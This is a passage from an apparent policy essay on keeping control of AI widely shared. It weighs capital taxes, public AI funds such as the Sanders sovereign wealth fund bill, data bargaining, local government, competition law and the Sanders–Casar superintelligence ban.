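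If the few handed the decision over, that would contradict the argument's last premise, but it would do little for everyone else, because a few people would still have chosen the handover. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar objection to Amodei's appeal to democracy, pointing out that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. Voters elect the governments that could stop these companies, but no government has yet asked its citizens directly whether the machines should be built.

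## Ways to keep decisions about AI widely shared

The argument that control of AI will become concentrated depends on every one of its premises, so people who want to prevent that outcome can choose which premise to act on. Governments could tax the owners of AI or make every citizen a part owner. They could also protect workers' bargaining power, spread access to the technology or slow its development. Some of these measures would give people an income but no say in how AI is used. Others would move control from companies to the government, which helps only if voters control the government.

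### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel would tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They prefer this to taxing what rich people spend, partly because the rich could put off spending until a later government cut the tax. Spreading the ownership of capital would also spread the power that comes with it. They would tax big inheritances in particular and top up small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than taxing people while they are alive.

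Albrecht replies that workers could end up paying for a tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less when capital is taxed. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. The table shows the long-run effect in a standard model where workers receive two thirds of output. The starting amounts are invented, and all amounts are per worker.

| | No tax | 50% tax on income from capital |
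|---|---|---|
| Capital | $600,000 | $212,000 |
| Return before tax | 5% | 10% |
| Return after tax | 5% | 5% |
| Wage | $60,000 | $42,400 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $10,600 |

Even if the government gave all the tax revenue to workers, they would have $53,000 instead of $60,000. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers could still avoid it by spending their money instead of saving it. But the model assumes that savers will not accept a return below 5 percent. Very rich people save much of their income whatever the return, so the real effect is probably smaller.

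The objection also weakens as automation proceeds. In the earlier model with tools and robots, once owners use robots, the wage depends on how productive the robots are, and adding or removing some capital does not change it. A tax would then not affect wages as long as owners still found robots worth building. A heavy tax on capital is therefore less risky for workers after automation than it is now, but by then they may have less power to demand it.

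Albrecht mentions taxes on land and consumption as alternatives. Trammell and Patel point out that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, so a tax on them could not raise more than that. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but ownership would continue to concentrate.

Owners can also move capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the second country has twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years. If robots that build robots earn 100 percent a year, this takes seven months. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories would not need skilled local workers and might operate at sea or in space. They conclude that taxing capital will require international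 agreement.

Countries have had limited success so far in taxing capital that can move abroad. More than 130 of them agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals' profits, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from its main rules. Twelve of the mostly rich countries in the OECD taxed people's net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Trammell and Patel expect AI capital to become easier to move. For now, it is harder to move because data centres need enormous amounts of electricity and most of the chips are already in the United States.

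### Public funds and citizens' shares

A government that owns shares in AI companies benefits from their growth without having to tax their profits. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or $1,000 for each American, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). It would also pay for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

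A fund with a 10 percent stake would pay much less:

- If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, all of them are worth $14 trillion, and 10 percent is worth $1.4 trillion.
- Paying out 5 percent of that each year would cost $70 billion.
- Divided among 350 million Americans, this comes to $200 each. Divided among everyone in the world, it comes to less than $9.

A 10 percent stake in Anthropic alone, at its November valuation of $1.5 trillion, would pay each American about $21 a year. Even these payments could not come from profits, because 5 percent of Anthropic's total value is $75 billion, more than its yearly revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The fund would have to sell shares every year, and its holding would keep its value only if the share price rose by about 5 percent a year. A stake has the advantage of growing with the companies. If they became ten times as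 valuable, the $200 would become $2,000.

Alaska's oil dividend is the best evidence on regular payments of this kind. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. But the payment has not been secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half because oil revenue had collapsed, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to the full amount. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the state's oil fund but not the dividend. The dividend also gives Alaskans no say in how oil companies operate.

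Norway's fund pays nothing directly to citizens. Parliament decides how much of it to spend and sets ethical rules for its investments, and the fund votes at company meetings. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's shareholders approved it with more than 75 percent of the vote. The fund owned only a little over 1 percent of Tesla, which was too little to block the package.

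The Sanders bill would give the public more control than either model. Its fund would have votes and seats on company boards, and a seven-member commission would oversee it, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Those powers matter more than the size of the stake, since at Anthropic even half the ordinary shares could not outvote founders who agree with each other unless the law also changed the voting rules. Companies or their shareholders could challenge the forced transfer of shares as unconstitutional.

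Public control would in practice mean control by whoever ran the commission. A president who could choose its members might gain influence over every leading developer at once, along with the income. Oil money seems to have harmed democracy most under a similar arrangement. President Trump has also discussed government stakes with AI companies, and PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that he and Sanders are both interested in the idea.

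A government could instead give each citizen a voting share. It would have to stop people selling their shares, or ownership could soon become concentrated again. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry.

### Bargaining over jobs and data

Unions directly protect workers' leverage, but displacement makes them harder to organise. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that AI removes jobs before the workers in them start to see themselves as a group. Knowledge workers have seldom joined unions, and many think of themselves as labour only after losing their jobs. Natali wants displaced workers to own the capital that replaces them, because a cheque can replace their pay without restoring their place in the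 economy.

However, few employers own the AI they use. A paralegal with shares in her law firm would benefit if AI raised the firm's profits, but she would have no claim on the company that made the model. Workers who own shares in their employer also risk losing their wages and savings at the same time. In 1994, employees of United Airlines accepted lower pay in return for 55 percent of the company and three of its twelve board seats. When United went bankrupt in 2002, their shares became almost worthless.

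Journalists, researchers and artists also produce information that AI developers want. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that these groups bargain over it together. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from any one of ten similar news archives and nothing more from a second. Publishers who sell separately have to undercut one another until the price is close to zero. If all ten sell through one organisation, they can ask for up to $100 million.

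The organisation could also limit what the developer does with its models, so this remedy could give people some control as well as income. But competitors who agree on a price usually break competition law. Vincent and colleagues want American regulators to create a safe harbour, a published rule that such joint ventures are legal. Publishers would also have to stop developers from taking their work without permission, and both sides would need a way to estimate how much the data improves a model.

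Authors have shown that acting together can bring in money. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was legal, so the authors' leverage came from the piracy. The settlement gave them no say over future models. Leverage over data may also shrink, because developers already have copies of much of the public internet, and AI can produce its own training material in subjects such as mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

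### Local government and decisions reserved for people

Myerson argues that if AI lets fewer people direct larger organisations, democracies will need to strengthen their local foundations. He has long held that local office lets politicians prove themselves to voters before they seek national power, which gives voters credible alternatives to the people already in charge. A mayor with her own staff and budget can also refuse to help a national leader who breaks the law.

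Myerson would also tax AI to pay for education. If employers pay less for human intelligence, people will have less reason to develop it, and firms may prefer to invest in AI because it cannot demand higher pay. He is especially concerned about towns that lose so many jobs that children grow up without seeing adults do work they might one day do themselves.

*AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) calls for local communities to make important decisions about AI. It draws on the farmers' movement that campaigned for limits on railway charges in the 1870s. Local councils have some leverage over data centres, which need land, water and power. But a company that cannot build in one county can often build in the next, and a data centre's location has little effect on how its models behave. National governments can also override local ones. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice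 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Legislatures can reserve some decisions for elected bodies. Germany's government, for example, needs parliament's approval to send armed forces into combat abroad. A similar rule could require a vote before the police or army replaced people with AI in certain roles. The rule would give the most protection if it covered jobs in which a person might refuse an illegal order.

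Other laws require a person, elected or not, to make the decision. Since 2018, European Union law has restricted when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. People can weaken such rules by approving whatever the software recommends. An official who signs 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. In 2023 the EU's highest court partly addressed this problem by ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Officials would still need enough time and enough knowledge of the work to disagree with the software.

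### Competition, public computing and open models

Competition law can limit how much of the market one developer controls, but it works slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. He barred Google from exclusive deals for its Gemini AI app as well as its search engine. New AI computing capacity now doubles about every nine months, so at that pace it would grow roughly a hundredfold during a case of that length. Regulators would probably achieve more by blocking mergers, especially in the kind of crash Wheeler warns about, when dominant companies could buy struggling rivals.

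Public computing power could help people who cannot afford to rent data centres. In 2023 a US federal task force proposed a national computing service for AI researchers that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A public service of the proposed size could help universities test models and train smaller ones, but it could not compete with the leading developers.

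Releasing a capable model's weights lets far more people use it. Vincent and colleagues doubt that this is enough to spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead of open ones and people need capital to profit from an open model.

Wide access also spreads dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a model could help anyone make a biological weapon, and one person in ten million wanted to make one, about 800 people worldwide would have both the intent and the help. A developer can reduce that risk by offering the model only through a service that blocks dangerous requests, but the developer then keeps control over what everyone may do with it.

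Trammell and Patel suggest that some capacity for harm might help to preserve democracy. They argue that people can have "real power" by being necessary for production or by being able to destroy things. They hope society could share enough destructive power for people to demand a say, but not enough to endanger the world. This seems a poor replacement for the power to strike. A strike usually needs thousands of people to agree, which gives them a reason to make demands that many people support, whereas one person could release a virus without persuading anybody.

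### The Sanders–Casar bill and its critics

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed stopping the most advanced AI altogether. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has four main parts:

- It would permanently ban superintelligence.
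- It would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research.
- It would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a model.
- It would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who said that superintelligence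 could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in September that existing models could automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the traits the bill forbids. Schlangen also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Schlangen is probably right about the bill's text. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. But a ban on possessing any system with one listed trait could reach many of the models that medical researchers now use.

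Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports a new agency and perhaps a pause of several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He would rather let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. Chinese developers are only months behind, so an American ban without an agreement could soon put the leading models under the control of people American voters cannot influence. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry had raised this objection, and he replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

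The bill would also let one government department decide which companies could release advanced AI. Marcus warns that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. The Pentagon's use of a supply-risk law against Anthropic is a reason to take this warning seriously. The danger would be smaller if approval came from a body that the president could not easily dismiss, and if its decisions could be appealed in court.

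Other proposals would do less. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that he hopes some Republicans would support. It would target only AI that improves itself. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). A moratorium would slow everyone down, but also protect companies that already own data centres from newcomers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from one Democrat and one Republican, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

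By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these bills. Most of the measures already in force deal with oil, search engines or automated decisions in general.

| Remedy | Enacted or in force | Introduced as a bill | Only suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Minimum tax on multinationals, with American companies largely exempt | | Steep global tax on capital; AI tax to fund education |
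| Ownership | Alaska's and Norway's oil funds | 50% public stake in large AI companies | Shares for displaced workers; Trump's talks about stakes |
| Bargaining | | | Safe harbour for bargaining over data |
| Institutions | EU limits on automated decisions | | Stronger local government; votes before automating the police or army |
| Market structure | Court limits on Google's exclusive deals; a 2025 California law to plan public computing | | Blocking mergers after an AI crash |
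| Slowing AI | | Superintelligence ban; data centre moratorium | Narrow ban on AI that improves itself |

### Acting while people still have leverage

If people lose leverage as automation proceeds, waiting makes all these remedies harder to win. Suppose a union negotiates every six years and the share of output its members can stop falls by a tenth each year. That share will have fallen to 53 percent of its original level by the next negotiation (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) and to 28 percent by the one after. A temporary ban on a machine is therefore worth much less to the union than a permanent one covering the same work, because the union would have to renew it with less leverage.

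Protest that fails to win a lasting change may reduce people's leverage. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, Etzioni describes a study of China which found that local unrest led governments to buy facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest. The same cycle would be harder to sustain in a democracy, where officials, unlike those in China, face competitive elections.

AI could also give voters more power. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects citizens to use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. But this helps only if voters can still remove a politician they catch lying.

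Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier after automation, provided democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work, and many people already regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. If they are right, the tax rate and the size of any dividend can be settled later, but rules about who decides, including those on elections, courts and human control of the police and army, are needed now. Albrecht's objection also supports waiting to set the tax rate, since a heavy tax on capital would harm workers more now than later.

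Putting a rule in a constitution can help it last. In Alaska, politicians halved the dividend, which depends on ordinary law, but could not spend the capital that the constitution protects. Such rules are hard to pass, however. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then approval by three quarters of the states. Constitutions also protect owners, as the possible challenge to the Sanders fund shows.

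People must also be able to enforce a rule without the permission of those it restrains, which Southern tenants could not do. A law reserving decisions for human officials would last longer if independent courts could strike down automated decisions and government offices kept enough experienced staff to do the work themselves.

Governments could also pass rules now that take effect only if displacement happens. For example, a law might transfer 1 percent of large AI companies' shares to a public fund for every percentage point by which the labour share falls below 45 percent. If the labour share fell to 35 percent, the fund would own 10 percent of each company. Owners who expect AI to complement workers would have little reason to oppose this, because they would expect to give up nothing. But owners would have to hand over the shares just as workers were losing leverage, so the law would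 work better if an independent trustee held the shares from the start.

Early rules can also be wrong. Nobody in 1920 could have written a sensible law about the Farmall tractor, and a definition of superintelligence written in 2026 may look strange by 2030. It would be safer to let an elected legislature amend the law at any time, and keep the old rule in force until it did, than to give the law an expiry date, as lawmakers often do. An expiry date would favour AI's owners if they had more leverage by the time the law expired.
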